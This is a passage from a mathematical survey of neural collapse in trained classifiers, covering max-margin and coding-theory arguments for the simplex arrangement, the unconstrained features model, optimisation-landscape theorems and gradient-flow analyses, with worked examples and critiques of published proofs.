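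The proof has two weak points. First, it writes the constraints with the centred means, but the theorem of Soudry and colleagues concerns a classifier without a bias, whose constraints contain the uncentred means. This can change the direction of the weights. If two classes have collapsed to (1, 1) and (3, 1), the centred means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but the max-margin weights without a bias are (−1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1). An unpenalised bias repairs the argument by absorbing the global mean, but gradient descent does not quite supply one. Soudry and colleagues show that treating the bias as an extra weight adds its square to the quantity being minimised. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the theorem to biases with their own learning rate, which changes how heavily the limit penalises them.

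The second weak point in the argument is that the theorem covers only "almost all datasets", and perfectly collapsed features are the kind of exceptional dataset it may not cover. This is probably harmless, because the troublesome cases in the two-class version are those in which an example sits on the margin without contributing to the solution, and in a simplex every class mean contributes.

The mismatch with practice is more serious, because the 2020 networks used weight decay, and with a fixed amount of it the best classifier is generally not the max-margin one. The symmetry of the simplex still gives NC3 in that case. If either loss includes a penalty on the size of W but not on the bias, and the classes are balanced, swapping two classes amounts to reflecting the simplex, which changes neither the loss nor the penalty. The penalty also makes the best W unique, so w_c must be unchanged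 by every permutation of the other classes, and only multiples of μ_c − μ_G have this property.

The max-margin argument for NC3 also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum did not qualitatively change the limit in their example, but that Adam had not reached the max-margin solution after two million epochs on a small dataset. The argument therefore applies much better to the SGD used in the 2020 experiments than to Adam. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) studies the same question for newer optimisers.

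Class balance matters less than the theorems suggest. At exact collapse with no weight decay, the MSE-optimal classifier maps each class mean to its one-hot label, and the max-margin problem has one constraint per pair of classes, so neither depends on the number of examples in each class. With weight decay, class sizes matter because larger classes count more in the loss, which breaks the symmetry.

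### When the means are not a simplex

With two classes, NC2 always holds, because the centred means sum to zero and so have equal lengths and opposite directions. NC2 can fail when there are three or more classes, even if NC1 holds. For example, if the centred means are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and every training example is exactly at its class mean, then NC1 holds. NC2 fails because the means have unequal lengths (2, √2 and √2) and the angles between them are unequal (135, 135 and 90 degrees).

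Here M Mᵀ is diagonal with entries 6 and 2. The pseudo-inverse divides the first coordinate of each mean by 6 and the second by 2, which gives the weight rows below. If the global mean is at the origin, all the biases are 1/3. The max-margin problem for cross-entropy has the same solution.

| Class | Centred mean | Optimal weight row | Score at (0.2, 0.1), without bias | Squared distance from (0.2, 0.1) |
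|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1/3, 0) | 0.067 | 3.25 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1/6, 1/2) | 0.017 | 2.25 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−1/6, −1/2) | −0.083 | 2.65 |

NC3 fails because the mean of class 2 points at 135 degrees from the horizontal axis, while the weight row for that class points at about 108 degrees. The squared distance between the normalised matrices, the 2020 measure of NC3, is about 0.27.

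NC4 fails as well. At (0.2, 0.1) the classifier picks class 1, but the nearest class mean is that of class 2. Along the horizontal axis, the classifier switches to class 1 at 0, while the nearest-mean rule switches at 1/3.

Yet both rules are right at all three means, so they agree on every training example. The same is true for any arrangement of the means, as long as the features have fully collapsed onto distinct means and the network classifies every training example correctly. NC4 is therefore nearly automatic on collapsed training points, which helps to explain why Zhao and colleagues found it in every network with training accuracy close to 100%. Away from those points, NC4 depends on where the decision boundaries lie, so the 2020 choice to measure it on test images was a good one.

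The example also reaches zero MSE loss. With the biases included, the scores at each mean are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the same scores that simplex means would produce. Beggas shows in general that the scores do not determine the features, because stretching the features in one direction and shrinking the weights to match leaves every score unchanged. Beggas also proves that, among all pairs of means and weights that produce these scores, half the sum of all squared entries is smallest when the means form a simplex and the weights are an exact copy of it. This quantity is 2 for the simplex pair and 2.31 for the lopsided example after the best overall rescaling.

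### Implications that do not run backwards

NC4 does not imply NC3. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all of an example's scores by the same amount, so it changes no decision. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* uses this fact to subtract the average row from W without changing the differences between scores. In a fully collapsed classifier whose class means form a triangle, adding (5, 0) to every row of W destroys NC3 but preserves NC4 for every input. Weight decay works against such a shift because, among all shifted versions of W, the one whose rows sum to zero has the smallest norm.

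NC3 and NC4 together do not imply NC2 either. For any class means, a classifier with weights μ_c − μ_G and suitable biases reproduces the nearest-mean rule exactly. For the three lopsided means, the biases −2, −1 and −1 work. The resulting classifier is self-dual and follows the nearest-mean rule at every point, but its means do not form a simplex equiangular tight frame.

It is also not the optimal classifier for those means. If NC1 holds and W is optimal, meaning that it is the pseudo-inverse of M, NC3 can hold only if all the non-zero singular values of M are equal. When the centred means span K − 1 dimensions, this forces them into a simplex. NC2 and NC3 are then equivalent, so a network with only one of them must have a last layer that is not optimal or features that have not collapsed. The condition on the dimension is necessary. Four means at the corners of a square in a plane satisfy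 M† = Mᵀ/2, so NC3 holds, but NC2 fails because opposite corners have cosine −1 and neighbouring corners 0.

NC2, NC3 and NC4 do not imply NC1, so a network could in principle show those three properties perfectly with no variability collapse. For example, the class means could form a simplex, with equal Gaussian noise in every direction around each mean. The noise adds the same amount to Σ_T in all the directions that the means span, so Webb and Lowe's formula still gives weights proportional to Mᵀ, however large the noise. The classifier also still picks the class with the nearest mean.

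A vanishing loss does not imply a simplex either. Beggas gives a three-class example with one example per class, whose score vectors are t times (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2). The correct class always has the highest score, and the cross-entropy tends to zero as t grows. But the cosines between the score vectors are −1/2, −1 and 1/2, whereas in a simplex all three would be −1/2.

### Why a simplex would be the ideal arrangement

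The theorems above assume NC2. Papyan and colleagues offered a separate argument for it, borrowed from the theory of communication over noisy channels. In their setup, a designer chooses a linear classifier and K class means, which can lie anywhere in a space with enough dimensions as long as none is longer than 1. The classifier receives the mean of a randomly chosen class, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, and must recover the class. In coding terms, the means are codewords, the limit on their length is a limit on signal strength, and the classifier is the decoder.

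Variability collapse corresponds to vanishing noise, so the designer cares about the limit as σ goes to zero. In that limit the probability of an error behaves like exp(−β/σ²), and the best design has the largest exponent β. The theorem is that the largest possible value is

β = K / (4(K−1)),

and that only a simplex ETF, in any orientation, attains it.

The proof relates the probability of error to the distances between codewords. The best possible decoder confuses two codewords only if noise moves the signal at least halfway from one to the other. The probability that Gaussian noise moves the signal at least a distance δ in a given direction behaves like exp(−δ²/2σ²), so the probability of confusing two codewords at distance D behaves like exp(−D²/8σ²). As σ shrinks, errors between the closest codewords dominate, so the designer has to make the smallest distance between codewords as large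 as possible.

A short calculation bounds the smallest squared distance between two class means. For any K vectors, the sum of the squared distances over all pairs equals K times the sum of the squared lengths, minus the squared length of the vectors' sum. If no vector is longer than 1, this is at most K². There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2K/(K−1), and the smallest cannot exceed the average. Dividing by 8 gives the exponent in the theorem. Equality holds exactly when every vector has length 1, the vectors sum to zero and all the distances are equal, which means the vectors form a simplex ETF. A classifier with these means as its weights and no biases attains the bound, because each decision boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment between two means.

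Papyan and colleagues gave a longer proof. To handle codewords shorter than 1, they claimed that the smallest sphere enclosing K points in general position touches all of them. This is false for a triangle with an obtuse angle, whose smallest enclosing sphere touches only the ends of the longest side. The theorem is still true, because the averaging calculation proves it without this claim.

When the lopsided means from the earlier example are shrunk until the longest has length 1, the closest pair is at distance 1. Their exponent is 1/8, a third of the 3/8 that an equilateral triangle achieves. But the simplex's advantage over mutually perpendicular means falls as the number of classes grows. Perpendicular means of length 1 have an exponent of 1/4, so the simplex is better by a factor of K/(K−1). The improvement is 50% for three classes, 11% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. By the coding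 argument, there is therefore almost no reason to prefer an exact simplex to perpendicular means for ImageNet.

The theorem identifies the best arrangement of the class means for a designer who already has variability collapse, faces noise of the same shape in every class and wants to minimise errors on new signals. Gradient descent instead lowers the loss on a fixed training set, moves the means only indirectly through the weights of earlier layers, and does not account for the errors that future noise would cause. Networks trained on random labels also collapse, although no arrangement of the means could help them predict the random label of a new image. Papyan and colleagues suggested that training finds the solution an ideal designer would choose, and left it to future research to explain how the dynamics of training lead there.

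## The symmetric arrangement as the minimum of an idealised loss

Papyan and colleagues showed that a simplex is the best arrangement of the class means when they can be placed anywhere. Several groups of mathematicians have proved that the collapsed configuration also minimises the training loss in a simplified network, which leaves out everything below the last layer.

### The unconstrained features model

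Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed the simplification in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). In a real network, the feature vectors depend on the inputs and on the weights of all earlier layers, so changing one weight moves many feature vectors at once. In the unconstrained features model, every feature vector h_{c,i} is a free variable that the optimiser can move anywhere in the d-dimensional feature space without affecting the others, and the inputs no longer appear in the problem. Some papers call this the layer-peeled model because it removes every layer but the last.

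*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* gives the model a form close to ordinary training with weight decay:

f(W, H, b) = (1/Kn) Σ_c Σ_i ℓ_c(W h_{c,i} + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖_F² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖_F² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Here ℓ_c is the loss for an example of class c, H is the d × Kn matrix whose columns are the feature vectors, and the three λ's set the strengths of the penalties on the weights, features and biases.

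Mixon and colleagues used MSE without penalties, which makes the collapsed configuration one of many minima. The lopsided class means in the previous section also reach zero MSE loss. So do features with added noise perpendicular to every weight vector, so not even NC1 follows. A theorem that singles out the collapsed configuration therefore needs penalties or a limit on the lengths of the vectors.

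The usual justification for treating features as free variables is that modern networks are overparameterised and can fit nearly any function on their training data. The theory requires only that the network can get close to the arrangement that minimises f. This is weaker than requiring it to produce every possible arrangement, which an 18-layer ResNet cannot do on CIFAR-10 because the features have 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million coordinates and the network has only about 11 million weights.

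The penalty on H is also a substitution, because ordinary weight decay applies to the weights of the lower layers, not to the features. The argument for it is that small weights and bounded inputs keep the features small. To check the substitution, the researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet, penalising only the last-layer features and the classifier. Compared with ordinary weight decay, the collapse measures behaved similarly, and test accuracy was 99.57% instead of 99.60% on MNIST and 77.92% instead of 78.42% on CIFAR-10.

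### Why cross-entropy leads to a simplex

The proof for cross-entropy derives a lower bound on f and then identifies the configurations that reach it. Its main tool is convexity. A convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in h.

Start with the examples of one class, for any fixed W and b. By convexity, moving all n feature vectors to their class mean μ_c cannot increase the loss. It also reduces the penalty, because

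Σ_i ‖h_{c,i}‖² = n‖μ_c‖² + Σ_i ‖h_{c,i} − μ_c‖²,

and the move removes the last term. A minimum therefore cannot have any scatter within a class. This is NC1, and it means that the rest of the proof needs only one vector μ_c per class.

Next, compare the wrong classes for one example. If the correct class has score 2 and the two wrong classes have 0 and 0, the cross-entropy is 0.24. If the wrong classes have 1 and −1 instead, their average is the same but the loss is 0.35. In general, let m_c be the gap between the correct score at μ_c and the average of the K − 1 wrong scores. By convexity of the exponential function,

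loss at μ_c ≥ log(1 + (K−1) e^{−m_c}),

with equality only when all the wrong scores are equal. Beggas proves a related result for the scores alone. Among score vectors that sum to zero and have a given length, cross-entropy is smallest for the one with equal wrong scores.

The right-hand side is itself a convex function of m_c, so the average loss over the K classes is at least log(1 + (K−1) e^{−m}), where m is the average of the gaps. Equality requires all the gaps to be the same. The biases cancel in this average, which leaves

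m = (1/(K−1)) Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, μ_c⟩,

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W.

Now the penalties come in. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in this formula is at most ‖W‖_F times the square root of Σ_c ‖μ_c‖². A large gap therefore requires long vectors, and long vectors increase the penalties. Combining this with the inequality x² + y² ≥ 2xy gives

f ≥ log(1 + (K−1) e^{−m}) + (K−1) ε m, with ε = √(n λ_W λ_H).

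The penalties reach their lower bound only if the rows of W sum to zero, each class mean is the same positive multiple of its weight row, and the penalties on W and H are equal. The last condition determines the multiple:

h_{c,i} = μ_c = √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) w_c.

This is NC3 with the scale included. The number of examples per class, n, appears because each class has one weight row but n feature vectors, all of which add to the penalty.

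Together, the equality conditions imply NC2. The rows of W sum to zero, so the K scores at every class mean add up to the sum of the biases. Since the gaps are also the same for every class, all wrong scores are equal across all classes. Each of these scores is a fixed multiple of ⟨w_c, w_j⟩ plus b_j. The inner product is symmetric in c and j, so b_c = b_j. All the biases are therefore equal, as are the inner products between different rows and the lengths of the rows. Vectors with these properties that sum to zero form a simplex ETF.

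The lower bound now depends only on m, and calculus gives its minimum, where the classifier assigns each wrong class a probability of exactly ε. For ten classes with 5,000 examples each, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.022, the correct class gets a probability of 0.80, and each feature vector is 0.45 times as long as the weight row for its class. Stronger penalties make the simplex smaller. If λ_H rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴, ε reaches 1/K and the simplex shrinks to a point, with every weight and feature equal to zero.

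### The two cross-entropy theorems

In *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Lu and Steinerberger (2020) proved an early version with one feature vector and one weight vector per class and no biases. Every vector is fixed at length one instead of being penalised for its length. If d is at least K − 1, the cross-entropy is smallest exactly when the feature vectors form a simplex ETF and each weight vector equals the feature vector of its class. For three classes, the smallest possible loss is log(1 + 2e^{−3/2}), or about 0.37 per example. The theorem does not cover NC1 because each class has only one feature vector.

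The theorem in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* applies to the full objective f, assuming balanced data with n examples per class and d ≥ K. At every global minimum, the rows of W form a simplex ETF, each feature vector equals √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) w_c, and all the biases are equal, and zero if λ_b is positive. The published proof of NC1 differs slightly from the argument above. It bounds the contribution of all Kn feature vectors at once, and the bound is tight only if each vector is the same multiple of its class's row of W. A simplex fits into K − 1 dimensions, so the lower bound on f is also attainable when d = K − 1. It does not fit into fewer dimensions, so smaller feature spaces need separate theory.

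Many real networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. Their features cannot be negative, so the global mean cannot be zero unless all the features are. Shifting every feature vector by the same amount and adjusting the biases leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, and the centred class means still form a simplex. But the shift increases the penalty on the features, so the theorem does not establish that a shifted simplex is the minimum when the features must be non-negative.

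### No bad local minima

Training might not find the global minimum. The objective f is not convex in all its variables together, because the scores contain the product of W and H. A non-convex function can have local minima, points that are lower than everything nearby but higher than the global minimum, and gradient descent can get stuck in them.

A toy version with one weight w and one feature h shows what happens instead:

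½(wh − 1)² + (λ/2)(w² + h²).

If λ is less than 1, this function has two global minima, where w and h both equal √(1−λ) or both equal −√(1−λ). Its gradient is also zero at the origin, where the function rises if w and h move in opposite directions and falls if they increase together. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the function curves downwards in at least one direction. If λ is 1 or more, the origin becomes the global minimum, just as the simplex shrank to a point under strong penalties.

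The second theorem in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* extends this to the whole model with cross-entropy, assuming balanced data and d > K. Every point where the gradient of f is zero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so every local minimum of f is global.

The proof compares f with a convex problem. Let Z = WH be the matrix of scores without biases. Among all ways of splitting Z into W and H, the smallest possible total penalty is √(λ_W λ_H) times the nuclear norm of Z, which is the sum of its singular values. Replacing the two penalties by this expression gives a convex problem in Z and b. Now let G be the gradient of the average loss with respect to the scores, and let σ be its largest singular value. At a point where the gradient of f is zero, there are two cases:

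- If σ ≤ √(λ_W λ_H), the point satisfies the optimality conditions of the convex problem, so it is a global minimum of f.
- If σ > √(λ_W λ_H), the point is a strict saddle, because the proof constructs a direction in which f curves downwards.

W has K rows in more than K dimensions, so some unit vector a is perpendicular to all of them. At a point with zero gradient, WᵀW is a multiple of HHᵀ, so a is perpendicular to every feature vector too. The proof moves the weights a small distance t along a, and the features along a as well, in a pattern taken from the singular vectors of G. With the movements scaled to balance the two penalties, the loss falls by about σt² while the penalties rise by √(λ_W λ_H) t². Since σ is larger than √(λ_W λ_H), the loss falls by more than the penalties rise.

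The researchers conjectured that the result also holds for d = K. Gu and Shen (2024) proved this for cross-entropy and MSE in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*. For cross-entropy, the proof uses the fact that the K entries in each column of G sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label both sum to one. This limits the rank of W to K − 1 wherever the gradient of f is zero, so a spare direction exists even when d equals K.

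Gradient descent from a random starting point almost surely avoids strict saddles, so in this model it should end at a collapsed configuration. This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and a path that passes close to a saddle can slow down for a long time. Studies of the same model examine how collapse develops during training.

### Mean squared error and other losses

For MSE, the size of the penalties matters more. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives every global minimum for balanced data. All the weights and features are zero if λ_W λ_H is at least 1/(K²n), which is the same threshold as ε = 1/K in the cross-entropy calculation. Below this threshold, every feature in class c equals √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) w_c, as for cross-entropy.

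The angles between the class means depend on the bias. If d ≥ K and the penalty λ_b on the bias is weak enough, the class means form a simplex. Without a bias, they are perpendicular to one another. For the penalties in the ten-class example above, the simplex appears whenever λ_b is below about 0.29. The experiments described so far used a weight decay far below this value.

Zhou and colleagues say that the model without a bias fails to reach a simplex. Under the definitions of Papyan and colleagues, it fails NC3, not NC2. Subtracting the global mean from K perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a simplex ETF, so the centred class means still satisfy NC2. But the weight rows line up with the uncentred means, so the squared distance between the normalised matrices, the 2020 measure of NC3, settles at 2 − 2√((K−1)/K). This is 0.37 for three classes and 0.10 for ten, and the value for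 ten would be easy to mistake for an ordinary plateau.

Every critical point of the MSE objective is also either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Zhou and colleagues proved this for every feature dimension d if the model has no bias, and for d > K if it has one. In their experiments with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the measures of NC1 to NC3 fell towards zero with SGD, Adam and LBFGS.

*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to two popular variants of cross-entropy. Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a mixture that gives each wrong class a small share α/K. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class, so examples with high p count for less. Both losses have a lower bound that depends only on the gap between the correct score and the average wrong score, and they reach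 it only when the wrong scores are all equal. Together with a condition that makes the best gap unique, this property implies that every global minimum has the collapsed form when d > K and the data are balanced.

The cross-entropy proof about local minima carries over unchanged to label smoothing, because label smoothing is convex in the scores. Focal loss is convex only in part of the space, which includes all points where the correct class has a probability of at least 0.21, so the guarantee applies only in that region. With ten classes, a network that starts by giving each class a probability near 0.1 starts outside it. This seems to matter little in practice. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent on the idealised focal loss always reached a collapsed configuration from random starting points. The measures of NC1 to NC3 also fell to small values in a 50-layer network trained on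 CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of the four losses.

### Fixing the last layer

If the last layer always ends up as a simplex ETF, training it should be unnecessary. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* tested this by fixing W as a simplex ETF from the start and training only the bias and the earlier layers. In the idealised model, fixing W makes the problem easier, because f is then convex in the remaining variables and so has no saddles.

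They compared fixed and learned classifiers for an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, which reached about 95% test accuracy. The networks with a fixed classifier matched those with a learned one in both NC1 and accuracy. Zhou and colleagues got the same result with MSE loss.

The researchers also reduced the feature dimension d to the number of classes K, which is large enough to contain the simplex. Setting d = 10 cut the parameters of the 18-layer ResNet by 20.70% and those of the 50-layer one by 4.45%, with accuracy on a par with the wider networks. Almost all of the saving on the smaller network comes from reducing d, although the paper's abstract attributes it to reducing d and fixing the classifier together. With ten classes and 512 features, the classifier has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Fixing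 the classifier saves much more when there are many classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the researchers calculated savings of 8.01% for a 50-layer ResNet, 11.76% for a 169-layer DenseNet and 52.56% for ShuffleNet, a network designed to be small.

The experiment gives the theory only limited support. It shows that fixing the classifier as a simplex does no harm, but it compared this only with learned classifiers, not with other fixed ones. Earlier work had already proposed fixing the last layer as a matrix with perpendicular rows, which the researchers note is almost identical to a simplex when K is large. Any fixed classifier with well-separated rows might have done as well. Fixing W also imposes the simplex, so the networks with a fixed classifier cannot show that training would find one.

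### What free features leave out

The main objection to the model is that it makes NC1 nearly inevitable, because it assumes that the examples of a class are interchangeable. For fixed W and b, f splits into separate terms, one for each feature vector, and the terms for all the examples of a class are the same function. With cross-entropy or MSE, that function is strictly convex, so its gradient vanishes at only one point. All the feature vectors of a class therefore coincide wherever the gradient of f is zero, which includes the global minimum and every saddle, even those where the classifier is useless.

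In real data, examples are not interchangeable. If a training set contains the same photograph twice with different labels, the model can give the two copies different feature vectors, but a network must give them the same one. The model also has no variable for how hard a dataset is, so it cannot explain why the final NC1 value in Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks was about eight times higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Because it defines features only for training examples, it makes no predictions about new ones. Mixon and colleagues acknowledged this from the start, writing that their choice "has no hope of generalizing to a test set".

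The penalty on the features acts on every direction of feature space, so the model predicts that the scatter within classes disappears completely. In the ResNet of Xu and Liu, however, part of that scatter kept rising.

Defenders of the model reply that the inputs matter little once a network is large enough. Their best evidence is the CIFAR-10 experiment with random labels, in which wide fully connected networks and wide ResNets both collapsed. This result is expected if the lower layers can place each feature vector almost freely. The argument is weaker for narrower networks, which collapsed less.

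Given this evidence, the model reasonably describes where very wide networks end up on their training data. The model is more informative about NC2 and NC3 than about NC1, because those two properties do not follow from free features alone. They also depend on the loss, the penalties, the bias and the balance between classes, all of which an experimenter can change.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* acknowledges two further limits. The theory cannot explain test accuracy, because infinitely many networks can produce the same collapsed features on the training set and still behave differently on new data. The model also assumes that training can make the lower layers produce the required features. Deep networks can be very hard to train, and the techniques that make them trainable, such as the shortcuts in a ResNet, work by preserving the structure of the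 input from layer to layer. Collapse discards that structure, and the paper does not resolve this conflict.

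## Whether gradient descent reaches the collapsed state

Even if the collapsed state minimizes the loss, gradient descent could settle elsewhere, or move so slowly that no real training run comes close. Without penalties, many arrangements reach the lowest possible loss, and only the path of training determines which one results. Kothapalli treats whether training reaches collapse as a separate question from whether collapse is optimal. The best answers so far come from the unconstrained features model, and they depend on the loss, the penalties and the starting point.

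### Small starts with mean squared error

Mixon and colleagues studied the MSE loss without penalties, ½‖WH + b1ᵀ − Y‖²_F, where the columns of Y are the one-hot labels. Their explanation of why training selects the collapsed minimum relies on gradient descent starting close to the origin, as is common in practice.

Let A = WH + b1ᵀ − Y be the matrix of errors. Gradient flow then follows the equations

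W′ = −AHᵀ, H′ = −WᵀA, b′ = −A1.

While W and H are small, their product WH is much smaller still, and Mixon and colleagues dropped it from A. The remaining equations have an exact solution, in which different parts of the starting point behave differently:

- The part in which every feature vector equals w_c/√n, and the rows of W sum to zero, grows like e^{√n t}.
- The part in which the features point the opposite way from their weight rows shrinks like e^{−√n t}.
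- The part that is the same for all classes changes by at most a factor of e^{1/(K√n)}.
- The scatter of the features around their class means stays constant.

The growing part satisfies NC1 and NC3, since each feature vector is a fixed multiple of its class's weight row. In this early phase, NC1 improves because the class means grow faster than the within-class scatter, which does not shrink.

The second step needs no approximation. Suppose that training starts exactly in the growing part, with all biases equal. Under the full equations, with WH restored, gradient flow never leaves this subspace. NC1 and NC3 hold throughout, so only NC2 is still open. It depends on the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, each of which obeys

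λ′ = 2λ(√n − λ).

This is the equation for logistic growth. With n = 4 examples per class and λ(0) = 0.01, the solution is

λ(t) = 2/(1 + 199e^{−4t}).

The eigenvalue reaches half its limit of 2 at t ≈ 1.32 and is 1.87 at t = 2. An eigenvalue that starts at 0.0001 follows the same curve later, reaching half its limit at t ≈ 2.48. At t = 1.9 the two eigenvalues are 1.82 and 0.18, so the weight rows are far from a simplex, and NC2 emerges only once the slowest eigenvalue is also close to 2.

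An eigenvalue that starts at zero stays at zero, because its growth rate is proportional to its size. W must therefore start with rank at least K − 1 to reach the collapsed state. With three classes and a rank-one W, for example, two classes can end up opposite each other while the third remains at the origin, where the classifier gives every class a score of 1/3. A random start avoids this almost surely when d is at least K − 1.

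The connection between the two steps is the weakest part of the argument. The linear approximation fails once W and H have grown, and Mixon and colleagues did not prove that the full flow stays near the subspace. They checked this in simulations with K = 3, n = 3 and d = 15, where runs with smaller initial W and H ended closer to exact collapse.

A short calculation closes part of the gap. The matrix WᵀW − HHᵀ stays constant along the full flow, because both products change at the same rate. If the start is tiny, WᵀW and HHᵀ therefore remain almost equal. If the loss also reaches zero with every bias at 1/K, then

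(WWᵀ)² = W(WᵀW)Wᵀ ≈ (WH)(WH)ᵀ = n(I − (1/K)11ᵀ).

Taking the square root gives WWᵀ ≈ √n(I − (1/K)11ᵀ), so the rows of W approximately form a simplex. No one has proved that gradient descent from a small random start reaches zero loss with those biases.

### The central path in trained networks

Han and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models with MSE loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using the 2020 training recipe. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because MSE needs extra rescaling to work well with many classes. The measures of all four properties fell, and NC1 tended to fall faster than it had with cross-entropy. ResNet and DenseNet were exceptions on STL-10, where they collapsed more slowly or showed inconsistent trends. Han and colleagues suspect that STL-10's larger images make the optimisation harder.

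They also split the MSE loss into three terms. Let W* be the best last-layer weights for the current features. Leaving out weight decay, and with the best bias for each set of weights, the loss is

½Tr(W*Σ_W W*ᵀ) + (1/2K)‖W*M − (I − (1/K)11ᵀ)‖²_F + ½Tr((W − W*)Σ_T(W − W*)ᵀ).

The first term comes from scatter within classes, and the second from wrong scores at the class means. The third is the remainder, which is zero when the network's own weights W equal W*. The central path is the set of states where the remainder is zero. In the plots of Han and colleagues, the remainder became negligible next to the first term early in training and stayed so through the terminal phase. They do not give a ratio, so the plots support the central path as an approximation but do not establish how accurate it is.

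The second term fell fastest, from which Han and colleagues infer that a network first arranges its class means into a simplex and then compresses the features around them. This does not follow, because the second term is also zero for unevenly arranged class means, provided the features have collapsed and the last layer is optimal. The formula also determines the order in which the terms fall. Let ω_1, …, ω_{K−1} be the non-zero singular values of Σ_W^{−1/2}M, which measure the separation of the classes relative to the scatter. On the central path, each ω contributes ω²/(2(K + ω²)²) to the first term and K/(2(K + ω²)²) to the second. The second contribution is K/ω² times the first, so it vanishes faster as the classes separate, whatever the angles between their means.

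For their theorem, Han and colleagues assumed free features, no weight decay, a global mean of zero and a last layer that is always optimal. They also rescaled the features continually so that Σ_W stayed equal to the identity matrix. This doesn't affect the scores, since the best classifier adjusts to any invertible linear change of the features. Under these assumptions, every singular value satisfies

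c₁ log ω_j + c₂ω_j² + c₃ω_j⁴ = t + a_j,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants shared by all the singular values and a_j depends on the start. For large t the fourth power dominates, so each ω_j grows like (t/c₃)^{1/4}. The different head starts a_j matter less and less, and the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest tends to one. The growth gives NC1, and the equal singular values give NC2 for the rescaled means.

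This solution is exact, but it describes an artificial form of training, since ordinary training does not rescale the features in this way. The rescaled means Σ_W^{−1/2}M form the simplex, so the original means need not form one if the scatter is larger in some directions than in others. Tirer and colleagues also found an error in the proof that extends the result to the usual NC1 measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K. The proof treats two eigenvalues as reciprocals, but in their counterexample the eigenvalues are 5/9 and 5.

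### Gradient flow without the rescaling

Tirer and colleagues dropped the rescaling, the zero global mean and the requirement that Σ_W be invertible. They kept the free features and the optimal last layer, and used MSE without a bias but with penalties on W and H. For any start with some scatter within classes, they proved that:

- the trace ratio Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B falls at every moment until it reaches zero;
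- e^{2λ_H t} Tr Σ_W decreases;
- e^{2λ_H t} Tr Σ_B increases.

The scatter therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^{−2λ_H t}. With λ_H = 0.01, it at least halves every 35 units of time. The trace ratio also shrinks exponentially, unless the penalties are strong enough to shrink the class means to the origin too. Without a penalty on the features, the scatter still decreases while the distances between class means increase. This is the strongest result on NC1 along the central path, but it does not cover NC2.

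Real features are not free, because they have to be computed from the output of earlier layers. To represent this, Tirer and colleagues added the term

(β/2Kn)‖H − H₀‖²_F

to the loss, where H₀ holds the features of an earlier layer. A large β keeps H close to H₀. The features stay near their starting point because this term holds them there, so their closeness is an assumption of the model, which the theorem does not explain. The best H is then approximately one short step, of length 1/β, along the gradient flow that starts at H₀. The theorem on gradient flow implies that, for large enough β, H has a lower trace ratio than H₀.

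The model therefore predicts that each layer reduces the scatter a little. The model best suits ResNets, in which each block adds a correction to its input. To test the prediction, Tirer and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, freezing the earlier layers, until it had ten hidden layers. Both the trace ratio and the pseudo-inverse measure fell as they added layers.

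They also calculated what happens to small deviations from collapse. If H₀ is almost collapsed, H keeps between a fraction 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β and all of a class's deviation, depending on the deviation's direction. With β = 100 and equal penalties, one step removes at most 1% of a deviation. The directions in which the whole deviation survives do not affect the scatter within classes, so NC1 improves more than the other properties. This is their explanation for why the measures of NC1 level off lower than those of NC2. A stronger penalty on the features removes more of the deviation, but a stronger penalty on W does not have this effect within a class.

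### Cross-entropy without weight decay

With cross-entropy and no penalties, the weights W and features H grow without limit, so they can converge only in direction. Soudry and colleagues showed that when the features are fixed, the weights converge to the max-margin direction. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* extends the analysis to features trained along with the weights, in a model without biases.

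The paper proves that the smallest margin in the training set is at most

(‖W‖²_F + ‖H‖²_F) / (2(K−1)√n),

and that only a collapsed configuration with ‖W‖_F = ‖H‖_F attains this bound. Collapse is therefore the max-margin solution when the features can move too.

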